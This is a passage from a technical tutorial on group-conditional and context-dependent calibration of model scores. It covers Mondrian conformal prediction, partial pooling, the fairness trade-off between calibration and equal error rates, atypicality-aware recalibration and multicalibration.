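On average, the variance of the estimate adds directly to the Brier score, so this noise adds 0.016 for the cells and 0.0016 for the pooled bins, a difference of 0.0144. As shown above, the gain from conditioning on group is the variance of the true accuracies among cases that share a score. Separate binning therefore improves the Brier score only if those accuracies have a standard deviation above 0.12. Fitting one number to each group's 100 cases adds much less noise. If all the scores are near 0.80, fitting ten temperatures improves the Brier score once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.04.

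In practice, groups are rarely the same size, and the smallest ones do worst. A group of 20 cases with a true accuracy of 0.95 has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and temperature scaling fails when there are none. Estimating even simple differences between groups can take a lot of data. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulate two groups in which a model detects 95% and 90% of the positive cases. One group makes up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group is positive. Estimating the 5-point difference to within 1 point 95% of the time takes at least 96,000 labelled cases.

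### Mondrian methods for prediction sets

The same idea works for conformal prediction sets. In the usual version, each calibration case gets a nonconformity score that is larger the worse the model's prediction fits the true outcome. For 90% coverage with $n$ calibration cases, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $0.9(n+1)$ rounded up. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold.

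Mondrian conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each group. van der Laan and Alaa (2024), in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, state the resulting guarantee for a prediction set $\hat C$ and any finite collection of groups:

$$P\bigl(Y\in \hat C(X)\mid G=g\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the guaranteed coverage. The guarantee needs no assumption about the model, but within each group the calibration and test cases must come from the same distribution. The guaranteed coverage is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. For a target of 90%, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 5 percentage points with 32 cases in a group and about 1.6 points with 355. With fewer than nine cases, the prediction set must include every outcome to guarantee 90% coverage.

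*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested the method on groups of these sizes. The models predicted how 4,591 American adults had answered a survey question about the expected impact of AI, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. Rafe and Das divided the respondents into 12 groups by race and education, with between 32 and 355 calibration cases each, and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. These were the main results for their best model, weighted to represent the US population:

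| Thresholds | Overall coverage | Average set size | Gap between best- and worst-covered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 90.5% | 3.240 | 13.5 points |
| Separate (Mondrian) | 90.8% | 3.275 | 14.7 points |
| Partly pooled | 90.6% | 3.251 | 13.3 points |

Separate thresholds made the sets slightly larger and the gap slightly wider. Rafe and Das attribute this to small groups, whose thresholds are too sensitive to chance features of the calibration data. Among Black college graduates, a group with 45 calibration cases, the Mondrian method raised average coverage from 86.7% to 92.5% by adding an average of 0.44 outcomes to each set.

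Most of the gap is probably noise in the test data, though, because the test groups were about as small as the calibration groups. If every group had exactly 90% coverage, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 12 points, and the gap with a single threshold was 11.5 points before weighting. Averaged over the 100 splits, group coverage with a single threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%, so there was little real difference for separate thresholds to remove. The experiment shows that separate thresholds can do harm when groups differ little, but it doesn't show that they fail when groups differ a lot.

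A common rule of thumb is to have at least 30 to 50 calibration cases per group and to merge smaller groups. The *Mondrian (Conditional) Calibration Playbook*, part of the documentation for the Python library Calibrated Explanations, gives this rule, for example. All 12 groups in the survey had at least 30 cases, so meeting the lower figure does not ensure that separate thresholds will help. The number of cases a group needs depends on how much the groups differ.

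### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between the pooled and separate estimates. Take a single score, say 0.80, and let $\bar y_g$ be the observed accuracy in group $g$ and $\bar y$ the accuracy over all groups. The partly pooled estimate is

$$\hat\theta_g=w_g\,\bar y_g+(1-w_g)\,\bar y.$$

Suppose the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\tau$ around the overall accuracy, and a single outcome has variance $\sigma^2$. With $n_g$ cases in the group, and enough data overall for $\bar y$ to be nearly exact, the expected squared error is

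$$w_g^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n_g}+(1-w_g)^2\,\tau^2.$$

The first term is the noise in the group's own data, and the second is the error from treating the group as average. Their sum is smallest at

$$w_g=\frac{n_g}{n_g+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

This is the same as weighting each source of information by its precision (the inverse of its variance), as Vasishth (2018) explains in *Hierarchical Linear Models*.

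If the overall accuracy is 0.80, then $\sigma^2=0.16$. With a spread $\tau$ of 0.05, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 64, so a group of 64 cases gets a weight of one half. If its observed accuracy is 0.90, the estimate is 0.85. At this size the separate and pooled estimates each have a typical error of 0.05, and their average has a typical error of 0.035. The weight is 0.2 for a group of 16 cases, 0.8 for one of 256 and 0.9 for one of 576. A group with no calibration cases gets a weight of zero and uses the pooled map.

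The spread has to be estimated from the data, and sampling noise makes the observed spread too large. *Hierarchical Bayes*, an online tutorial, therefore subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the group means. For example, if ten groups of 100 cases have observed accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.064 and an average sampling variance of 0.0016, the estimate of $\tau^2$ is $0.0041-0.0016=0.0025$, so $\tau$ is 0.05. If the result is negative, one sets $\tau$ to zero and pools completely. With only a few groups, the estimate of $\tau$ is very uncertain.

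Rafe and Das used the same formula for their partly pooled thresholds, with a constant of 50 in place of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Partial pooling undid most of the harm from separate thresholds, but the gap was hardly smaller than with a single threshold. Partly pooled thresholds also lose the Mondrian guarantee of coverage in every group.

For maps with parameters, one can pool the parameters. *Clustered Calibration* (2025), which applies the idea to groups found by clustering, first fits a pooled map with parameters $\theta_0$. It then fits each group's parameters $\theta_g$ by minimising the group's log loss plus a penalty,

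$$L_g(\theta_g)+\lambda\,\lVert\theta_g-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

and uses the calibration data to choose $\lambda$. A value of zero gives separate maps, and a very large one gives the pooled map. For temperatures it makes sense to penalise differences in $\log T$, so that halving and doubling the temperature count equally. In the two-regime example, where the pooled temperature is 1, going halfway on this scale would give corrected scores of 0.88 in A and 0.72 in B.

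Ji and colleagues estimate how strongly to pool the groups at the same time as they estimate the maps. Each group has its own beta calibration map with three parameters. They assume that the groups' parameters come from a shared distribution, and they estimate its centre and spread too. This gives a range of plausible maps for each group, which is wide if the group has few labelled cases. They use the maps to predict the outcomes of unlabelled cases, and so to estimate differences in accuracy between groups. On several standard data sets, this reduced the estimation error considerably compared with using the labelled cases alone. These results support the maps only indirectly, because the test measured error in the estimated differences, not calibration in new cases.

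Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average across groups, but not necessarily for every group. Suppose a group of 64 cases has a true accuracy of 0.65, while the overall accuracy is 0.80. The pooled estimate for that group will be 0.725 on average, so the model will remain overconfident by 7.5 points. The only real solution is to collect more data from that group.

### Choosing how much to pool

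Whether to use a pooled, partly pooled or separate map is a question that held-out data can answer. Log loss is a suitable measure because, unlike ECE, it has no upward bias in small groups. A simple test goes like this:

1. Divide the calibration set into five parts, each with the same mix of groups.
2. Leave out one part, fit all three kinds of map to the other four, and choose the strength of pooling using only those four.
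3. Compute the log loss of every left-out case under each map, after clipping probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Repeat until each part has been left out once.
4. For each pair of maps, take the difference in log loss case by case, then compute its average and standard error.
5. Choose the map with the lowest average loss, unless a simpler one is within about one standard error of it. Refit the chosen map to the whole calibration set.

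Comparing the maps case by case matters because much of the variation in log loss is common to all of them. In the two-regime example, the separate maps reduce log loss by 0.077 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across cases. About 80 held-out cases are enough for the average to reach two standard errors. If the two accuracies were only 3 percentage points apart, reaching that threshold would take about 11,000. A small calibration set can therefore justify separate maps when the groups differ a lot, but it can't rule out small differences.

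The same test can decide how finely to divide the groups. For example, one could start with a pooled map, then try separate maps by region, by hospital and by ward, stopping when the held-out loss no longer improves. Partial pooling makes fine divisions less risky if each ward's map falls back on its hospital's and each hospital's on its region's. After many comparisons, the chosen division's loss will look better than it really is, so the final estimate should come from data not used to make the choice. It also helps to check the differences group by group, because a large improvement for 1% of the cases barely changes the average.

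### The conflict with equal error rates

When the groups are made up of people, calibration within groups can conflict with another idea of fairness. A well-known example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant in the United States will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated for both groups.

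Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend that the tool labels high-risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders that it labels low-risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. If $p$ is the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends, then

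$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

In the COMPAS data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%, the FPR would have to be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. No choice of threshold avoids this as long as the PPVs are equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider calibration within groups together with two further conditions:

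- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the event happens have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for people for whom it does not happen.

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. If they hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. Let $f$ be the average score among negative cases in a group, and let $m$ be one minus the average score among positive cases. If the group is calibrated, its average score equals its base rate $p$, so

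$$p(1-m)+(1-p)f=p,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m=\frac{1-p}{p}\,f.$$

For each group, this is a straight line through the origin, with a slope that depends on the base rate. Balance requires both groups to have the same $f$ and $m$, so if their slopes differ, balance is possible only at the origin, where both errors are zero.

Fitting separate maps can therefore create an imbalance that was not there before. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show by how much. For any score that is calibrated overall,

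$$\text{miscalibration}+\text{imbalance}=\text{Brier score}\times\bigl(P(A\mid Y=1)-P(A\mid Y=0)\bigr).$$

Miscalibration is a weighted average of the difference between the groups' observed frequencies at each score. Imbalance is a weighted average of the difference between the groups' average scores for each outcome. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

In the two-regime example, 59% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones come from A, so the last factor is 0.469. Before correction, the Brier score is 0.16 and the total is 0.075, all of it miscalibration, since every answer has the same score. With separate maps, the Brier score is 0.1375 and the total drops to 0.064, but all of it is now imbalance, with correct answers scoring 0.95 in A and 0.65 in B. Better predictions reduce the total, but a correction that leaves the Brier score unchanged can only reduce one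 kind of unfairness by increasing the other.

Several replies accept the theorem but relax one of its conditions. Pleiss and colleagues keep calibration but equalise only one of the two error rates. In the group with the lower error, their method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. No calibrated method does better with the same information, but this one helps nobody in the other group, and they note that most practitioners would object to withholding predictions at random. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) instead proposes collecting more information on some people. With the same information budget, this gave both groups substantially lower error rates than randomisation did.

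Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be calibrated and the decision based on it to have equal error rates across groups. Suppose a decision rule has equal error rates and, in each group, more than half of the people it selects are positive and fewer than half of those it rejects are. Each person's score can then be the fraction of positives among people in their group who received the same decision. These scores are calibrated, and applying a threshold of 0.5 to them reproduces the decisions. Their algorithm looks for more detailed scores that are also calibrated and lead to equal error rates, and it removed the error-rate differences in the COMPAS data. The method needs sufficiently informative data and gives up some accuracy to make the error rates equal.

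Another option is to leave some cases undecided. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, note that even with calibrated scores, a single threshold generally gives the groups different PPVs. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, one group's selected cases might all score 0.76 and another's 0.95. If the system defers randomly chosen cases until the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups, the groups have equal error rates and predictive values among the cases it decides. This may mean deferring cases with confident scores. The theorem still applies to the whole process, including the decisions on deferred cases.

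How serious the conflict is in practice depends on the data. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real data sets which found that the practical trade-off is often smaller than the theorems imply, because allowing small violations of each condition can be enough to satisfy them all approximately. This fits Elzayn and Goldin's identity, in which the total is small if predictions are accurate or the groups have similar base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal PPVs can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. Weakening calibration does not always remove the conflict, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates are also incompatible with a weaker form of calibration.

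One can also reject one of the conditions as a requirement of fairness. Brahmbhatt and colleagues call a model fair if it predicts each outcome as often in each group as it occurs, which calibration within groups guarantees. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, however, his argument does not cover systems that base predictions about one person on data from many others, as most do. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues, against COMPAS's defenders, that calibration isn't necessary either, because in ordinary hiring nobody regards a lack of it as unfair bias.

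The purpose of the score may be a better guide than a general ranking of the criteria. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, since a missed case is the main harm. For detention it suggests equal false positive rates, because a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, calibration comes first, and separate maps are easiest to justify in this case.

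## Maps that change smoothly with a context variable

Age and distance from the training data have no natural groups, so one can make the temperature a function $T(c)$ of the context variable $c$. If one instead cuts the variable into bands and fits a separate map to each, patients aged 49 and 50 may get quite different corrections, and each map is fitted without any data from neighbouring bands.

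### From separate temperatures to a function

A simple choice that keeps the temperature positive is

$$T(c)=e^{\alpha+\beta c}.$$

As with a single temperature, the fit minimises log loss. For $n$ calibration cases with logits $z_{i,k}$, true classes $y_i$ and contexts $c_i$, it looks for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T(c_i)}}{\sum_k e^{z_{i,k}/T(c_i)}}.$$

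If $\beta$ is zero, this is ordinary temperature scaling. Suppose regimes A and B from the earlier example are the ends of a scale from 0 (familiar inputs) to 1 (unfamiliar inputs). They need temperatures of 0.47 and 2.24, so $\alpha=-0.75$ and $\beta=1.56$, and the temperature halfway is 1.03. A raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.95 at the familiar end, 0.79 halfway and 0.65 at the unfamiliar end.

Every case helps to determine both parameters, so cases in one part of the scale inform the correction in all the others. The effect is easier to calculate for accuracy than for the correction. Suppose 1,000 calibration cases are spread evenly over the scale, with a true accuracy near 0.80. In each of ten bands, the observed accuracy has a standard error of 0.04. A straight line fitted to all the cases has a standard error of 0.013 in the middle and 0.025 at the ends. Partial pooling also shares data,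 but it pulls every band towards the overall average, regardless of which bands are neighbours. The line has to be roughly the right shape, however. If overconfidence peaks in the middle of the scale, a straight line will miss the peak that separate bands would show.

Some restriction of this kind is necessary. No temperature minimises log loss on a calibration set without errors, so none does for a single correct prediction. A function flexible enough to give every case its own temperature would therefore memorise the calibration set and give no useful temperatures for new cases.

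### Atypicality-aware recalibration

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, chose a context variable that exists for any input, namely how unlike the training data it is. They define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a(x)=-\max_y\,\ln P(X=x\mid Y=y),$$

so an input is atypical if it would be unusual in every class. To estimate the densities, they take the features $h$ from the classifier's last hidden layer and fit a normal distribution to each class of the training data. Each class has its own mean $\mu_y$, but all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, because separate matrices would have too many parameters to estimate well. Apart from a constant, the atypicality is then

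$$\tfrac12\,\min_y\,(h-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_y),$$

half the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the data's own spread. They also tried the average distance to the five nearest training examples. For language models they used minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the prompt.

Test inputs were sorted into five equal groups by atypicality. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the uncorrected ECE on ImageNet was 2.1% in the most typical group and 7.8% in the least typical. Among inputs with similar confidence, the atypical ones were more overconfident, so atypicality provided information that the confidence score lacked. Temperatures fitted separately to each group rose steadily with atypicality.

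Their map replaces the separate temperatures with a formula:

$$\ln q_y=\phi(a)\,\ln p_y+S_y-\ln Z,\qquad \phi(a)=c_0+c_1a+c_2a^2.$$

Here $p_y$ is the model's probability for class $y$, $q_y$ is the corrected probability, and $Z$ makes the $q_y$ sum to one. The factor $\phi$ acts as $1/T$, so it should fall as atypicality rises. The terms $S_y$ raise or lower each class by a fixed amount and can change the predicted class. As $\phi$ falls, these terms have more influence, and the prediction for a very atypical input moves towards a fixed distribution over the classes. The map has three parameters plus one per class, all fitted by minimizing log loss.

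These are the ECEs in the least typical fifth of the test data:

| Classifier and data | Atypicality measured by | Uncorrected | One temperature | Atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Normal distributions | 7.8% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 7.6% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | Normal distributions | 14.2% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Normal distributions | 37.1% | 10.5% | 10.9% |
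| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | Normal distributions | 6.5% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The method helps, but not consistently. It gave no benefit on CIFAR-100 and almost none on ImageNet when the distance was computed from nearest neighbours. Both ImageNet versions included the class terms, which suggests that these terms were not the main source of the gain there. The test also somewhat favours the method, because the same variable defines the groups and is an input to the map. *Clustered Calibration* raises the same objection to evaluating binning methods on their own bins.

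The class terms matter a great deal when some classes have many more training examples than others. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 11% to 32% in the rarest fifth of the classes and fell from 72% to 63% in the most common fifth. The calibration and test sets were balanced, so the class terms could adjust for rare classes being more common there than in training. A pooled map with class terms could make the same adjustment.

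For prediction sets, Yuksekgonul and colleagues returned to discrete groups. They divided the cases into six ranges of confidence and six of atypicality, and gave each of the 36 combinations its own threshold. This improved coverage among atypical inputs. With one conformal method, the average set for ResNet-50 shrank from 21.3 labels to 15.6. With another, it grew from 4.2 to 9.1 because the original sets had been too small for the difficult cases.

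### What the theorem on overconfidence proves

Yuksekgonul and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about a simple classifier. It assumes that:

- the inputs have $d$ features and follow a standard normal distribution;
- there are two classes, with $P(Y=1\mid X=x)=\sigma(\beta^*\cdot x)$ and a coefficient vector $\beta^*$ of small length;
- the classifier is a logistic regression fitted to $n$ training cases by log loss, so it has the correct form;
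- $n$ is large, and the ratio $d/n$ is a small constant;
- atypicality is $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$, half the squared distance from the centre of the data.

Divide the inputs into equally common ranges of atypicality, and let $u$ be the classifier's confidence in class 1, where that is the class it predicts. The theorem concerns the average, within each range, of

$$u-P(Y=1\mid \hat P=u),$$

where $\hat P$ is the classifier's output. This average is never negative, and it is larger in each range than in the one before.

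In the proof, the fitted classifier is slightly overconfident when $d/n$ is above zero, and its overconfidence increases with $u$ up to a confidence of about 0.73. A small $\beta^*$ keeps most predictions below that point. Atypical inputs tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so the classifier is more confident on them and therefore more overconfident.

However, the probability in the formula is the accuracy among all inputs with confidence $u$, typical or not. The theorem therefore shows that atypical inputs tend to receive the scores at which the classifier is most overconfident, and a pooled map could correct that overconfidence. The case for a conditional map rests on the experiments, in which confidence exceeded accuracy by more on atypical inputs than on typical inputs with the same score.

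### The skin-lesion experiment

In their best-known test, Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked whether atypicality could stand in for a group label. Fitzpatrick17k is a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs with annotations of skin tone from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They trained image classifiers to sort the photographs into nine kinds of skin condition, and used a quarter of the data for calibration:

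| Skin tone | Calibration images |
|---|---|
| Unknown (annotators disagreed) | 131 |
| 1 and 2 | 1,950 |
| 3 and 4 | 1,509 |
| 5 and 6 | 555 |

They compared a single temperature, a separate temperature for each of these groups, and the atypicality-aware map, which did not use the skin tones. Over ten random splits, the atypicality-aware map improved accuracy and ECE in every group. Its ECE was 7.2% in its worst group, close to the 6.2% that the other two methods reached in their best group. Its accuracy was 69% in its worst group, while the other two methods reached 63% in their best group. Separate temperatures gave almost the same results as a single one.

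Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the map beat a method that knew the true groups because some groups were too small. Small groups can explain only part of the result. For two-class scores near 0.80, the noise in a fitted temperature would shift the corrected score by roughly 4 percentage points with 131 cases, 2 with 555 and 1 with 1,950, so only the smallest group has a serious problem. If noise had dominated, the separate temperatures would also have done visibly worse than the single one.

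More likely, the skin-tone groups needed similar temperatures, but the images within each group needed different ones. A group temperature applies the same adjustment to typical and unusual photographs of patients with the same skin tone. The atypicality-aware map varies the adjustment with how unusual the image is, and it is fitted on all 4,145 images at once.

The methods also aren't quite comparable, because the atypicality-aware map has nine class terms, one for each class, that the others lack, and temperature scaling cannot change accuracy at all. About 66% of the photographs show inflammatory conditions, so a classifier that always gave that answer would have had higher overall accuracy than the 63% above. The class terms may have raised accuracy largely by favouring the most common class. A fairer test would add the class terms to both the single-temperature and skin-tone-temperature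 methods. The experiment shows that a good map does not always need group labels, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from atypicality.

### Alternatives with other inputs

Three other methods from the same period also correct each case individually, but from different information.

In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) train a second network to compress the classifier's features into fewer dimensions, where each class follows its own normal distribution. A small network then turns a case's log density under each class into a temperature. Cases tend to be easy to classify near the centre of a class and to be misclassified far from any centre. On CIFAR-10, animals generally received higher temperatures than vehicles, which are easier to tell apart.

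In *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021) compute a temperature from only the classifier's ten largest logits, sorted in descending order. They use a network with two hidden layers of five nodes each, and fit it by minimising squared error instead of log loss. The method can assign different temperatures to two equally confident answers when one has a single close rival and the other has many distant ones. It doesn't use anything outside the model's output, such as a patient's age. With two classes, it is practically a pooled map.

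Local recalibration, or LoRe, has no temperature. Luo and colleagues replace a case's confidence with the weighted accuracy of the calibration cases in the same confidence bin:

$$q(x)=\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ was correct and 0 otherwise, and the weight $k$ shrinks with distance between features, as in their local calibration error. If the neighbourhood is very wide, the method becomes histogram binning. If it is very narrow, the new confidence is the outcome of the nearest case, 0 or 1. Setting $k$ to 1 within a known group and 0 outside it gives separate histogram binning for each group.

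| Method | Information used | Fitted parameters | Example of the gain over one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypicality-aware | Class probabilities, distance from training data | Number of classes + 3 | ImageNet, least typical fifth: ECE from 4.9% to 3.1% |
| Sample-dependent | Logits and features | Millions | CIFAR-100: ECE from 3.76% to 2.95% |
| Parameterized | Ten largest logits | 91 | ImageNet: ECE from 1.85% to 1.34% |
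| LoRe | Confidence bin and features | None, but it stores the calibration set | Crime data, largest gap in any group's bins: from 0.52 to 0.35 |

The results in the last column are not comparable across methods, because the tests and measures differ. However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their map directly with that of Joy and colleagues, which has millions more parameters. On the least typical fifth of inputs, the larger method had an ECE of 4.7% on ImageNet and 10.1% on CIFAR-100, and neither method was consistently better.

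The gains Joy and colleagues reported varied widely. On Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50's ECE was 7.64% with a single temperature and 4.51% with their method. On CIFAR-100 images with added blur, noise or weather effects, WideResNet's ECE fell only from 12.28% to 12.17%.

The network of Tomani and colleagues improved most over a single temperature on an ImageNet classifier whose ECE the single temperature had raised from 2.98% to 5.91%. Their network reduced it to 1.43%. A four-parameter variant of temperature scaling came close to the network on three of the five ImageNet classifiers. With 10% of the calibration set, or 1,250 images, a single temperature had an ECE about 30% lower than the network's on average, but with 20% the network already had a much lower ECE.

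LoRe beat even the maps that used group labels. In the hair-colour recognition task, the largest gap in any bin of any group was 0.17 with LoRe, 0.26 with separate histogram binning for each group and 0.67 with a separate temperature for each group. However, a maximum over so many bins is very sensitive to chance, and a method that concentrates its scores in fewer bins has fewer chances to produce an extreme gap. LoRe did not always improve overall calibration, as its ECE was 0.7% on ImageNet, against 2.2% with one temperature, but 2.8% in the hair-colour task, against 2.0%.

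### Later versions and comparisons

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that using one temperature for all cases may correct some ranges of confidence too much and others too little. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) learns one nonlinear transformation of the logits for all cases instead of a temperature for each case. The context can also be a domain or a task. Multi-domain temperature scaling predicts a temperature for each domain, and Thermometer predicts one for each language-model task. Learned miscalibration fields estimate the calibration error at each input.

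*CaliPPer* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses distance from the training data to recalibrate models that predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a given target. It estimates from labelled data how often positive and negative predictions are right at each distance $d$, and fits a smooth curve to each of these two rates. A new score stays close to its raw value where both curves are high and moves towards the base rate where the predictions become uninformative. If the predictions at some distance are worse than chance, the map reverses them.

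In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the chance that a true binder scores above a non-binder improved in 22 of 30 combinations of model and independent test set, by up to 0.20 on unseen targets. It hardly changed on test data close to the training data (about −0.003 on average). These are gains in ranking, which a single temperature cannot produce in a two-class problem, and they do not measure calibration directly.

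*Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) presents a successor to LoRe that trains a recalibration map for all class probabilities. The paper reports large improvements in local calibration with competitive overall calibration. The method's theoretical guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit, and the paper notes that weighted averages over neighbours can be noticeably biased in smaller samples.

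No large benchmark yet shows which of these methods is best. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments, but only on maps that take just the model's predicted probabilities as input, which excludes atypicality-aware recalibration and LoRe. General-purpose learners such as boosted trees did poorly as recalibration maps in those experiments, so training one on the score and a context variable may not be a good substitute for using a map with a suitable form.

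### Where smooth maps break down

Smooth maps are least reliable where calibration data are sparse, as they are for the most atypical inputs. Luo and colleagues bound the number of cases sufficient to estimate local calibration error. This number grows with $1/\alpha^4$, where $\alpha$ is the average weight that a random case receives at the point with the least data nearby, so halving $\alpha$ multiplies it by 16. Widening the neighbourhood raises $\alpha$ but brings in cases that are less alike.

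Outside the range of the calibration data, the shape of the formula determines the estimated accuracy. If we fit a quadratic instead of a line to the earlier example of 1,000 cases spread evenly over a scale, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 0.019 in the middle of the scale and 0.038 at the ends. It rises to 0.16 when we extend the curve past either end by half the width of the scale.

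The atypicality-aware formula is also quadratic, so the temperature need not keep rising with atypicality. Suppose the fit is $\phi(a)=0.8-0.2a+0.05a^2$, with $a$ in standard deviations from the mean. The temperature, $1/\phi$, rises from 1.25 at the mean to 1.67 at two standard deviations, as it should. But it then falls to 0.71 at six standard deviations, so the map would raise the confidence of the most atypical inputs. If the last term were subtracted instead, $\phi$ would be negative at three standard deviations and the map would reverse the model's ranking of the classes, apart from the effect of the class terms. A simple safeguard is to hold the temperature constant outside the range of the calibration data. This prevents extreme values there but doesn't ensure that the temperature is correct.

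A context variable may also carry no information. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested the hypothesis that the calibration error of click-prediction models grows with the time since training. Over ten days of data it did not, and neither the time since training nor the date alone described the pattern. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when a model was miscalibrated, but it sometimes did harm. In the binding task, how informative the variable was depended on the choice of distance. The correlation between distance and performance averaged 0.87 in magnitude for Zheng and colleagues' combined measure but 0.43 for a simple distance based on one part of the receptor.

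A useless variable does more harm when it adds more parameters to the map. As a rough guide, each unnecessary parameter adds $1/(2n)$ to the expected log loss on new cases, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, two extra parameters add 0.001, which is negligible. Ninety add 0.045, more than half of the 0.077 reduction that the perfect conditional map achieves in the two-regime example. There is therefore little risk in trying a formula with a few parameters, provided that it is kept only if it lowers held-out log loss.

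## Calibration over many overlapping groups

Separate calibration maps work only when groups do not overlap, because each case must have one corrected score. Most groups that people care about do overlap. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes is an older patient, a woman, a diabetic and a patient of her hospital, so four separate maps would give her four different scores.

### Why separate maps fail

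Suppose a model gives every patient a 0.20 risk of a complication. The true risk depends only on age, but diabetes is more common among older patients:

| Patients | Share | Score | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, diabetic | 40% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Older, not diabetic | 10% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Younger, diabetic | 10% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Younger, not diabetic | 40% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Separate maps by age would add 0.10 for older patients and subtract 0.10 for younger ones. Complications occur in 26% of diabetics and 14% of other patients, so separate maps by diabetes would add 0.06 for diabetics and subtract 0.06 for the others. An older diabetic gets 0.30 from the age maps and 0.26 from the diabetes maps. Adding both adjustments gives 0.36, which is too high because it counts part of the effect of age twice.

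One option is to fit a separate calibration map for every combination of attributes. That works with four combinations, and scores that are calibrated in every combination are also calibrated in any larger group made up of them. But ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so a calibration set of 10,000 cases would leave about ten for each map. Fixing the values of any selection of the ten attributes and ignoring the rest defines 59,049 groups. The larger ones have plenty of data, some with thousands of cases, but the groups overlap, and every patient belongs to 1,024 of them.

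Multicalibration requires approximate calibration in every group of a chosen collection. The collection can exclude groups that are too small to check.

### The definition and its tolerance

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced the idea. Let $\mathcal G$ be the collection of groups and $\alpha$ the tolerance. A score $S$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if

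$$\bigl|E[Y\mid S=s,\,X\in g]-s\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G \text{ and every score } s.$$

The condition may fail for up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group's cases, because some scores occur too rarely to check. Every group must also make up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population.

The groups can be defined by any simple rule, such as a combination of up to four attributes or a short decision tree, and need not involve race, sex or other sensitive attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying. Those scores are calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for its creditworthy members. If a rule in the collection identifies these members, multicalibration requires their scores to be calibrated too.

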